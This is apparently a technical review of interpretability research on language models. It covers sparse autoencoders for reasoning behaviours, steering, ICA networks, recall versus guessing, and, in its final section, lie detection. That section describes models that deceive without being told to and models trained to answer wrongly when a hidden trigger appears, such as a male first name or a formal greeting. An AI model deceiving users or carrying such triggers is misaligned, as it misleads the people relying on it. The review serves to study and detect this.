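A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. In the Top-K version,

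$$z=\mathrm{Top}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes a strength for each component, Top-K keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the components' directions, weighted by these strengths. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction $\hat x$. If only one component were active, at a fixed strength, this would be the k-means objective.

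Most SAEs for language models have more components than the activation has dimensions. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used only 5 to 50, so that the number of components would set the number of reasoning mechanisms. They set k, the number of components active at once, to 3 because they assumed that a sentence involves one to three mechanisms. With 15 components, there are 455 possible sets of three.

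The researchers studied nine reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family were trained with reinforcement learning, four were trained with distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B was trained with both methods. The data were 430,122 sentences from answers to 12,102 MMLU-Pro questions. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained SAEs of ten sizes at six layers of each model. For each component, they gave the language model o4-mini 100 of the sentences that most activated the component and 100 random sentences from its cluster, and used it to generate a title and a description.

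Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each set of categories. It tested whether the descriptions were enough to sort sentences correctly, rated how well sentences fitted their categories, and judged how many pairs of categories had distinct functions. The average score rose with dictionary size, so the researchers chose sizes near where the gains began to level off, as many brain-imaging studies do. They tried only multiples of five, and settled on five categories for one model, ten for four models and 15 for the other four.

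They also rescaled each score so that a model's worst setting got 0 and its best got 1. This helps compare settings within a model, but it cannot show that one model's categories are as good as another's. Venhoff and colleagues nevertheless cite these scores as evidence that the categories are similarly good across types of training, which matters for their main argument.

To test stability, they trained an SAE with 15 components five times on the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model. When they matched components across runs, 93% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the average was 0.89. The SAE they chose for that model had ten components and used a different layer.

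The threshold of 0.7 may also be too low. According to an appendix, the directions within a single SAE were nearly parallel, with cosines "near 1.0". If those cosines were 0.98 and a pair from different runs had a cosine of 0.89, swapping one member of the pair for any other component from its run would still give a cosine of at least 0.77, which is above the threshold. The test needs a baseline showing the cosines of wrongly matched pairs.

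### The data, the chosen size and the names

All nine sets of categories include at least one for recalling facts or formulas and at least one for arithmetic. This agreement probably comes from the data, since the models differ in size and training and the SAEs come from different layers. But both are also easy to recognise in the text, from phrases like "I remember that" or from numbers.

The finer divisions depend more on dictionary size. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model, with five categories, has one for "Metacognitive Markers" such as "Wait" and "Let me think". The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 15, spreads similar sentences over "Reevaluation Signals", "Metacognitive Self-Prompts", "Acknowledging Uncertainty" and "Validating reasoning steps". Some of this may reflect a real difference between the models. But the distilled 32-billion-parameter model has separate categories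 for "Recalling Formulas" and "Recalling Scientific Laws and Formulas", which look like one behaviour split in two.

Other categories reflect the questions. Seven of the nine models have a category confined to law, such as "Recalling Legal Doctrines", and MMLU-Pro contains many legal questions. QwQ-32B has one called "Speculating answer choices", which covers guesses about what the missing multiple-choice options were. That category would probably disappear if the prompts included the options.

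The naming model, o4-mini, makes such categories sound more like mechanisms than they are. Venhoff and colleagues tell it that the sentences play a similar role in reasoning, and ask it for their "precise cognitive function". As a check, one person named 15 categories from the sentences alone. Eight names matched o4-mini's, six matched partly and one did not match, which they count as agreement on 14 of 15. Where the names differed, the person tended to describe the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties"), while o4-mini tended to describe an operation ("Applying Known Formulas").

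Comparing an SAE's categories with a taxonomy made from text alone would help to show what the activations add. If the two were much the same, the activations would have contributed little. *TRACES* (2026) made such a taxonomy by having GPT-4o-mini label 3,840 reasoning steps freely, then merging the resulting 162 tags by hand. Another option is to remove the topic before naming the components. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) supplies the earlier steps during reconstruction, so the components need to represent only what the current step adds.

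### Steering a base model with the categories

Venhoff and colleagues also built a hybrid model to test whether the categories have causal effects. The base model generates the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. If both models predict the same next token, the hybrid keeps it. Otherwise, the SAE finds the strongest category in the reasoning model's activation, and the hybrid adds a vector for that category to the base model's activation. The researchers trained these vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token. A small network sets how strongly each vector is applied.

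They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid recovers:

$$\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning}-\text{base}}$$

On three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering only 5 to 12% of tokens. The paper gives 11% for distilled models, but this matches its table only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The fairest comparison is between three models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B. Their accuracies on MATH500 were:

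| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model alone | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their procedure for training vectors could have failed to find good ones, which would also explain the low recovery for distilled models.

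The controls show that the choice of vector matters. In two models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap. Choosing the category at random lowered this to 20–28%, and random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

But these controls do not test whether the SAE's categories are better than other ways of dividing the same tokens. If the researchers had trained one vector for each k-means cluster, or for each common next word, applying the wrong vector would probably have hurt accuracy too. A comparison with a single vector trained on all the disagreements could also show how much the categories add.

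The hybrid also gives up the main advantage of overlapping components, because it uses only the strongest one at each token. This can make the names misleading. For the distilled 14-billion-parameter model, 82% of the steered tokens on MATH500 fell under "Problem Restatement". Restating the problem is unlikely to account for most of the differences between a base model and a reasoning model. O4-mini chose the name from whole sentences, but the component may respond to something else in single tokens.

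### Reflection and backtracking in RISE

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a much larger SAE to one of the same models. Its method, RISE, splits a trace at line breaks and records the activation at each break.

| | Venhoff and colleagues | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Questions | MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 500 from MATH |
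| Activation | Sentence average, layer 4 | Line break, mainly the final layer |
| Components | 15 | 2,048 |
| Source of the names | o4-mini, in its own words | GPT-5, from three given labels |

The SAE in RISE needs no labels, but Zhang and colleagues used labels from GPT-5 to define the first behaviours they report. GPT-5 marked each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to another approach) or other, and they then looked for the components most active on each kind of step. On a two-dimensional map, the components for reflection and backtracking formed fairly compact but overlapping groups.

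Both taxonomies include reflection, which the smaller SAE splits between "Reevaluation Signals" and "Validating reasoning steps". The smaller SAE has no separate category for backtracking. The closest is "Suggesting Possibilities", which includes sentences with "alternatively". Zhang and colleagues did not look for counterparts to the other categories, such as recall or arithmetic, so the two studies provide little evidence about the number of behaviours.

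For steering, they averaged the components specific to reflection into a single direction w of length one and changed the activation h at the end of each step:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,w\,(w^\top h)$$

With α = 1, this removes the part of the activation that lies along w. On the AIME25 mathematics problems, removing it reduced the average number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 73.6, and doubling it raised the average to 131. Intervening along w also changed reflection on science and logic questions, although the SAE was trained only on mathematics.

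The effect is consistent, but removing the direction left 81% of the reflection steps in place, so most reflection does not depend on it. The intervention acts at the final layer, so it could work mainly by making "Wait" more or less likely as the next word. Labels from a keyword list containing "Wait", "verify" and "make sure" matched GPT-5's labels on more than 85% of steps, so the count of reflection steps depends heavily on such words.

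Zhang and colleagues also describe confidence as a new behaviour found by the SAE. They searched for the components that most reduced the model's uncertainty about the next token, then steered with them. Reflection steps fell from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while the model answered one fewer of the 30 questions correctly. The effect is large, but the same search would have found the most confidence-raising components in any dictionary, so the result does not show that confidence is one of the natural divisions of the model's activity.

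### Why sparse components can follow cue words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain why an SAE may detect the cue word "Wait" more easily than the reasoning around it. Suppose the cue word always adds one unit in the same direction. The rest of the reasoning has the same total strength but varies randomly over 100 directions, so its typical strength in each is only 0.1. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every strength, and sets anything smaller to zero, keeps 64% of the cue word's squared strength but only about 1% of the rest.

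They tested this with features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few cue words into non-reasoning text. For the remaining features, another language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

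Ma and colleagues did not test very small dictionaries, so their result does not directly refute Venhoff and colleagues' categories. It applies more closely to RISE, which also selects components by comparing labelled groups of text. Both taxonomies should be tested in the same way, for example by adding "I remember that" to a calculation and checking whether the recall component becomes active.

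Training a separate SAE for each condition makes the conditions harder to compare. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* whether written reasoning is a distinct computational regime. They trained one SAE with 65,536 components on a model's activations from written reasoning, and another on its activations from direct answers. Among the 20 most active components, average strength was about 9.0 with reasoning and 11.7 without, and the maximum was about 75 with reasoning and 60 without. But the two SAEs also differed in amount of training data, batch size and number of passes through the data, any of which could affect these values. One SAE trained on both conditions would give a fairer comparison.

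### Functional networks from independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA), which Allen and colleagues used on brain scans, treats the recorded signals as a mixture of independent sources:

$$x_t=A\,s_t$$

For a language model, $x_t$ holds the outputs of its neurons at token $t$, $s_t$ holds the strengths of the components at that token, and each column of $A$ gives each neuron's weight in one component. A neuron can belong to several components, and several components can be active at the same token.

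Neither A nor $s_t$ is known, so ICA relies on the fact that a mixture of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do. For example, if two independent signals have the same excess kurtosis, which measures how much more often they take extreme values than a bell curve does, an equal mixture of them has half as much. ICA first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, then looks for the directions in which the data are least like a bell curve. The analyst still chooses the number of components, and *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) notes that this choice affects the components found in brain scans.

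Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to the outputs of the feed-forward layers in three models. They extracted ten template networks from 100 pooled texts, then ten networks from each of 100 other texts. They counted two networks as similar if the shared neurons made up more than 20% of the neurons in the two combined, so two networks of 30 neurons each would need to share at least 11.

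GPT-2 produced many matches. For code, the ten templates had 1,021 matches in total, but 100 texts yield only 1,000 networks at ten per text, so some networks must have matched more than one template. ChatGLM3-6B produced only 19 matches across all four kinds of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and need more than ten components, but the result could also mean that the networks in ChatGLM3 do not recur.

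Two random sets of 30 neurons from GPT-2's 9,216 would share only 0.1 neurons on average, so random selection does not explain the matches. But a few neurons with large outputs on almost any text could appear in many networks without forming a functional group. A better baseline would run ICA on artificial data with the same variances and correlations but no independent sources. The study reports neither this baseline nor whether repeated runs on the same text give the same networks.

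When the researchers switched off all ten networks, which together contained less than 2% of GPT-2's neurons, its accuracy at classifying news fell from 86% to 56%. Switching off a random 15% of neurons lowered it only to 85%. The effect of switching off a single network varied, with accuracy falling to 68% for one network of 15 neurons but only to 85% for another of the same size.

GPT-2 clearly depends on these neurons, but random neurons are a weak control because ICA may favour neurons with large outputs. A better control would mask the same number of high-output neurons, chosen without ICA, to test whether masking the networks has a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, masking lowered accuracy to zero on several tasks with only two possible answers, where guessing would score about half. The model had therefore probably stopped giving usable answers, so these results are weak evidence about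 the function of any network.

Liu and colleagues also masked every neuron outside the networks, using 10 to 512 components. On the grammar test CoLA, GPT-2 scored 78% with 256 components, which contained 2,109 neurons, but 61% with 512 components, which contained only 1,409. On this and several other tasks, accuracy rose steadily with the number of neurons kept, whatever the number of components. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer any particular number of components.

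In *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), the same group used networks to identify related models. They extracted 64 networks from each of two models using ten texts, and tracked each network's average activity from token to token. They correlated all 4,096 pairs of networks across the two models and took the highest average correlation as the score. Llama-2-7B scored 0.95 with its chat version. The chat version scored 0.83 with a model that had received 700 billion tokens of further training. Models they considered unrelated scored 0.17 to 0.38.

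Taking the best of 4,096 pairs raises the score by chance, but too little to explain those values. If the two models' responses were unrelated and tokens were independent, the highest average correlation over ten texts of 300 tokens each would be about 0.07. Models without shared origins therefore seem to share some responses to the text. The margin between related and unrelated models is also narrow, because Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.46 with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Scores from many more unrelated pairs would show how often a value that high occurs without shared origins. A high score requires only one matching pair of networks, so the other 63 networks in each model may have no counterpart.

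### Whether the overlap is real

Both methods make assumptions about how components overlap. A Top-3 SAE can assign three components to a sentence in which the model does only one thing. ICA assumes that components are independent, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes may be false for the features of a language model. It is certainly false for exclusive regimes, because only one can be active at a time. If K such regimes are equally common, the on-off signals of any two have a correlation of −1/(K − 1), or −0.33 for four regimes.

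Averaging over a sentence can also make regimes appear to overlap. The model may recall Lindgren's birth year in the first half of the sentence and check the sum in the second, with only one regime active at each token, but the sentence average would contain both. To test for real overlap, an analyst could measure the recall and arithmetic components at every token, without fixing how many can be active, and check whether both are ever strong at the same token.

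## Recall, heuristics and guessing

The recall components that Venhoff and colleagues found may respond to phrases like "I remember that" rather than to recall itself. Short factual prompts allow a cleaner comparison of recall and guessing, because the wording can stay almost the same whether or not the model can recall the answer. If recall and guessing look alike inside the model even on these prompts, clustering can't separate them.

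### Sorting predictions into four categories

Saynova and colleagues categorised predictions by checking whether each one completed a fact, whether it stayed the same when the prompt was reworded, and whether a shallow cue could explain it. The three cues were an answer that overlaps with the name, a name typical of some place, and a prompt that favours the same answer when a word like "He" or "It" replaces the name. Popularity in the table is based on Wikipedia page views.

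| Category | Subject | Prediction | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Real, popularity above 1,000 | Correct, in the top three for at least five phrasings, no cue found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |
| Heuristics | Invented | In the top three for at least five phrasings, one type of cue found | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
| Guesswork | Real, popularity up to 1,000 | In the top three for only one phrasing | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" |
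| Generic text | Taken from Wikipedia | An ordinary next word, with no fact to complete | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" → "book" |

Under these rules, a prediction that appears for two, three or four phrasings counts as neither recall nor guessing. The rules also make the categories differ in more than processing, because every recalled fact has a popular subject and every guess has an obscure one. Heuristic predictions provide a partial control because they are consistent, like recalled ones, but their subjects don't exist.

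### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing estimates which parts of a model matter for a prediction. The researchers first run the prompt normally and record the probability of the predicted token, $P_{\text{clean}}$, along with the model's intermediate results. They then add random noise to the vectors for the name, which usually lowers the probability to some value $P_{\text{noised}}$. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one recorded result at one token and layer. The share of the lost probability that returns is

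$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{noised}}}{|P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{noised}}|}$$

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and restoring one result raises it to 0.4, that result recovers 60% of the drop. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where information about the name matters.

Recall depended most on the end of the name, while guesses depended most on the end of the prompt. For heuristic predictions, no single position was decisive. These predictions also had to stay the same when the prompt was reworded, so consistency alone cannot explain why recall peaks at the end of the name, but familiarity with the name still could. An equal mixture of recall, heuristics and guesses produced the same peak, so an average map can hide predictions that the model makes in other ways.

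Saynova and colleagues also blocked the last token's attention to the name. This lowered the probability of the prediction by up to 80% for recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. Because the 40% is an average, it could mean that every guess depends somewhat on the name, or that some "guesses" are really recall and others don't depend on the name at all.

Some evidence suggests a gradient within the categories. The main maps used the predictions with the highest probabilities. For the lowest-probability predictions, the last token mattered more, as it does for guesses. Saynova and colleagues suggest that their confidence check may need improvement, or that models may behave differently when a prediction's probability is low.

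Their classifier rarely confused recall with guessing. For GPT-2 XL, it mistook 15 of 250 recalled facts for guesses and 15 of 250 guesses for recall. It confused recall with heuristics more often, labelling 52 of the recalled facts as heuristics. These figures may be too favourable, because the 1,322 recall examples for GPT-2 XL cover only 191 facts, and a random split would put rewordings of one fact in both the training and test sets. The classifier also used causal tracing results, which would not normally be available for clustering.

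### Components for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched existing SAEs, mainly for the Gemma 2 models, for components that indicate whether the model is familiar with an entity. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

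For each component j and entity type t, they measured how often the component was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The component for known entities was the one that maximised

$$\min_t\left(f_{j,t}^{\text{known}}-f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}}\right)$$

where f is the share of names on which it was active. Reversing the subtraction gave the component for unknown entities. Taking the minimum means that a component has to work for all four types. The unknown component was active on "Michael Joordan", for instance, while the known one was active on "Michael Jordan".

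The SAEs learned their components without labels, but the researchers needed labels to find these two. The result therefore shows that the dictionary contains directions related to familiarity, but not that an analyst would have noticed them without labels. The components may also be more switch-like than the underlying activations. This type of SAE sets any strength below a threshold to zero, so a component would turn on abruptly even if familiarity rose smoothly.

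Steering suggests that the directions affect whether the model refuses to answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown component raised refusals to nearly 100% on 100 questions about unknown entities. It could also make the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known component slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model stopped refusing and gave a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a made-up player, which had to be a guess because there was nothing to recall.

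The pushes were about twice the length of the activation, so they may have produced states that the model never reaches on its own. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two components because steering along a direction can change behaviour without showing that the model normally uses that direction. A second experiment by Ferrando and colleagues is less open to this objection. They altered the model's weights so that nothing could write to the unknown direction, and refusals fell sharply.

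Some attention heads move facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown component reduced their attention even to known names. The component may therefore help determine whether the model looks up a fact.

Familiarity with a name doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for components that differed between right and wrong answers, and the best one in Gemma 2B reached an AUROC of 0.73, which means the two groups overlapped considerably. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

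### Stored facts that the model fails to recall

A wrong answer can look like a guess even when the model has stored the right one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model hasn't stored from those it has stored but can't recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original article up to where the fact appears, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four questions correctly without the article, two asking for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse.

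By this test, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without writing out reasoning. Popularity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the most popular facts and 94.5% of the least popular. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the most popular and 63.3% of the least popular.

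The definitions create part of this gap, because a fact counts as stored if it passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would appear to store 99% of facts and know 66%. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. GPT-5 also missed 17% of its stored facts on questions in the original direction alone, which suggests that some failures of recall are real.

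When models built for reasoning used it, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and only 5 to 20% of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning helps models recall stored facts. However, the results could be similar if facts differed only in difficulty, because stored facts would be closer to the threshold for counting as recalled.

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. The models failed on 67 to 93% of the facts, depending on the model and language, and for 91 to 98% of these failures the right answer never appeared in eight attempts. They conclude from this that the knowledge is missing, whereas Calderon and colleagues found stored facts by supplying context that direct questions lack. Eight failures on a direct question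 are therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing. The two conclusions could both be right, since the studies used different facts and mostly different models.

Neither study shows whether activations distinguish a fact the model has stored but fails to recall from one it hasn't stored. Some classifications of errors also group the two cases together. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), for example, uses "confabulation" for errors where the relevant memory is absent or inaccessible. *HACK* (2025) separates errors made when the model has stored the fact from errors made when it hasn't, and uses steering to check the distinction.

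Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, studied cases where three small models could match an object's name to its description but could not produce the name. He measured how similar the activations were for a description and its paraphrase. In one model, they were less similar when naming failed than when it succeeded, but this result was not robust. In another, they were about equally similar in both cases, and the results for the third were inconclusive. These findings give little reason to expect failed recall to form an obvious cluster of its own.

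### Errors that resemble recall

A model can also give a wrong answer by following a strong association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the city is often mentioned with his name. They put 12,293 questions about the parents, spouses and birth dates of real people to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

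Errors were classified by how much the model's predictions changed when attention to the person's name was blocked. An error was "associated" if the change exceeded the average change for correct answers and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Activations at the last token separated correct answers from unassociated errors, with silhouette scores of 0.40 in Llama and 0.33 in Mistral. The scores were about zero for associated errors. A classifier trained on Llama's activations was also better at detecting unassociated errors (AUROC 0.93) than associated ones (0.69). Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model draws on what it has learned about the person, rather than whether the answer is true.

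This is the best evidence that clustering might find something like recall and guessing, because it uses plain activations and keeps the middle cases. It also implies that the resulting "recall" cluster would contain many confident errors. But the silhouette scores don't show a gap between groups, since points spread evenly along a line score 0.63 when the line is cut in half, and noise in other directions would lower that value. The groups could also differ in their mix of questions about dates and relatives, which would separate them by wording.

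Much of the apparent difference in processing may also reflect how well known the person asked about is. Among the least popular people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% among the most popular. Page views alone distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, and the probability of the answer did so with an AUROC of 0.86.

A measure computed without labels can also pick up familiarity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured how concentrated the activity was across neurons in four Polish models before they began to answer. One of his measures was the inverse participation ratio, which is 1 if a single neuron carries all the activity and 1/d if d neurons share it equally:

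$$\frac{\sum_i a_i^4}{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)^2}$$

The better of his two measures separated famous from obscure but real entities with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 at every model size. But the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. Among athletes the models knew, right answers were much harder to separate from wrong ones. The signal reflects whether a model recognises a name, and a model that does may still guess the details.

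### Clustering before comparing with labels

*Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in clustering activations first and comparing the clusters with errors afterwards. The researchers gave models false claims with invented citations, reduced the activations to 100 dimensions and clustered them with k-means. The clusters showed no obvious pattern, although two had a slightly higher share of false responses.

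Mao and colleagues chose the K that brought each cluster's error rate closest to 0 or 100%, so the clustering was not completely independent of the labels. That rule favours many small clusters, because a cluster of one point always scores perfectly. They also took five layers from each false response but all 32 from each accurate one, so differences between layers could affect the error rates. The labels came from GPT-4.1, which was right 75% of the time on a separate test. The design is too weak for its negative result to rule out separate groups.

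*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses density-based clustering and chooses its settings without labels. But it clusters only statements that the model stops affirming as true when conditions change, so it looks for themes among unstable judgements and cannot rediscover the split between stable and unstable ones. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) has a better design for discovering regimes. It clusters solutions without labels, then tests whether the clusters change when a prompt asks for a different approach and compares this with the effect of a paraphrase. However, it studies mathematical methods and allows no fewer than five clusters.

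No published study appears to have separated recall from guessing by clustering activations and only then checking the labels. The supervised results show that activations contain some of the information needed to tell them apart, but k-means divides data along large differences, and Doimo and colleagues found clusters based on subject matter and answer letters. Knowingly false answers would add another distinction to recover.

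### How a gradient can look like two groups

The number of times a fact appears in the training data varies continuously, but recall can look almost all-or-nothing. Suppose n documents state a fact and the model's chance of producing it is

$$p=\frac{n}{n+1000}$$

Suppose also that facts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one document to a million. The chance is between 10% and 90% only for the 32% of facts with n between about 111 and 9,000. The other 68% would look clearly known or clearly unknown, although the same smooth rule applies to all the facts.

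Aijaz and colleagues found even fewer facts between the extremes. They called a fact known if at least 75% of the answers were right, unknown if fewer than 25% were, and weak otherwise. For the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, 12.9% of the Arabic facts were known and 83.1% were unknown, so only about 4% were weak. A steeper curve would explain this, and so would their sampling method, which makes likely answers even more likely.

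When new answers were drawn, only 59.6% of weak labels stayed the same, compared with 98.9% of unknown labels. The weak category could still be real, because labels based on eight answers can change by chance. A fact that the model gets right exactly 25% of the time would be labeled "unknown" in 37% of such tests.

Comparing extremes also makes a continuum look like two separate groups. If familiarity were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a measurement with random noise of standard deviation 0.3 would separate the top and bottom tenths with an AUROC of about 0.98, but the top and bottom halves with only about 0.86. Brzezinka compared famous names with obscure or invented ones, and Aijaz and colleagues trained their classifier on known facts and facts the model had missed in all eight attempts. High scores in such comparisons could come from either two groups or one continuum.

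Page views did not explain the second result. Aijaz and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 from activations and at most 0.60 from page views. But page views are only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that the relevant measure is the number of training documents that state the particular fact in a form the model can retrieve. The activations may track that number better than page views do. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict from activations whether an entity had appeared in the training data at all, with more than 90% success in models above two billion parameters.

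Studies of memorised text also suggest that there is no sharp boundary between what a model has memorised and what it has not. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the model's losses on training text and new text overlapped heavily, much more than they did for random strings of bits. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different measures disagree on when a string starts to count as memorised.

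*Beyond Frequency* (2025) offers some evidence for separate groups, because word frequency and repetition affected memorised text much less than other text. However, it defined the groups by how much the model had memorised, and scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary, which may partly explain the smaller effects. Memorising a passage may also work differently from recalling a fact. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes verbatim memory as spread over many triggers in the text.

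Familiarity can vary gradually and still produce two distinct ways of answering, if a component cuts off attention to a name once familiarity falls below some level. The unknown-entity component could work like this. The entities that Ferrando and colleagues discarded, for which the model got exactly one attribute right, would be a good test. On questions matched for wording and topic, an abrupt drop in attention to the name as familiarity falls would suggest two kinds of processing, while a steady decline would suggest that recall and guessing are two ends of one scale.

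## Truth and deception without labels

If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Norway", it may have guessed wrong. Or it may have the correct answer, Sweden, stored and be playing a character who thinks otherwise, following an instruction to lie, or misleading the reader without being told to. The text is the same in all four cases, so researchers have looked for differences in the activations.

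### Four ways to produce a falsehood

Researchers usually call a statement a lie if the speaker believes it is false. With a language model, they have to infer the belief from behaviour. *Did you lie?* (2026) keeps only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and takes those answers as evidence of what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asks each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt and treats a consistent answer as the model's default belief.

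| Case | What the model does | Evidence the label requires |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Gives a false answer because it lacks the right one or fails to recall it | Wrong answers under a neutral prompt too; no intent to mislead |
| Role-play | Answers as a character would | The right answer under a neutral prompt; to count as deception, also a reader who does not know it is a performance |
| Instructed lying | Gives a false answer because the prompt asks for one | The right answer without the instruction; the intent is the prompt writer's |
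| Unprompted deception | Misleads although nothing in the prompt asks it to | The right answer under a neutral prompt, and honest answers once the reason to mislead is gone |

Studies differ on whether a false answer given in role-play is a lie. *Did you lie?* warns that a role-play prompt may lead the model to sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer is not a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count the same answer as a lie because the user reads the same misinformation whether or not the model believes it.

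Training can also produce lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes data from models that learned to answer reading questions wrongly whenever the prompt began with a male first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting. These models answer other prompts correctly, but there is no sign that they are trying to achieve anything by misleading the user.

### Contrast-consistent search

One approach is to identify what the model represents as true and compare that with its output. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches the activations, without labels, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

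CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", where one version is true and the other false. Burns and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each version. The most obvious difference between the versions is the final word, so they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.

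A linear probe then converts the two activations into probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that each version is true. Training minimises

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

averaged over all pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first by answering 0.5 every time. A probe that ignored the activations would give both versions the same probability p, at a cost of (2p − 1)² + p². The lowest this can go is 0.2, at p = 0.4, whereas confident and opposite answers cost nothing.

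Exchanging every 0 and 1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't be used to tell which side of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy on the test data, so their scores use a small amount of label information. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after calibration, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%.

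They also tried two variants closer to ordinary clustering, both of which use the difference between the two activations in each pair. One splits these differences at zero along their top principal component. The other searches for a direction along which the differences fall into two groups. The variants scored 70.1% and 70.2%, so the logical constraint in the loss added only about one percentage point. The contrast pairs seem to account for most of the accuracy, because the two activations in a pair differ in nearly nothing except the answer and its truth.

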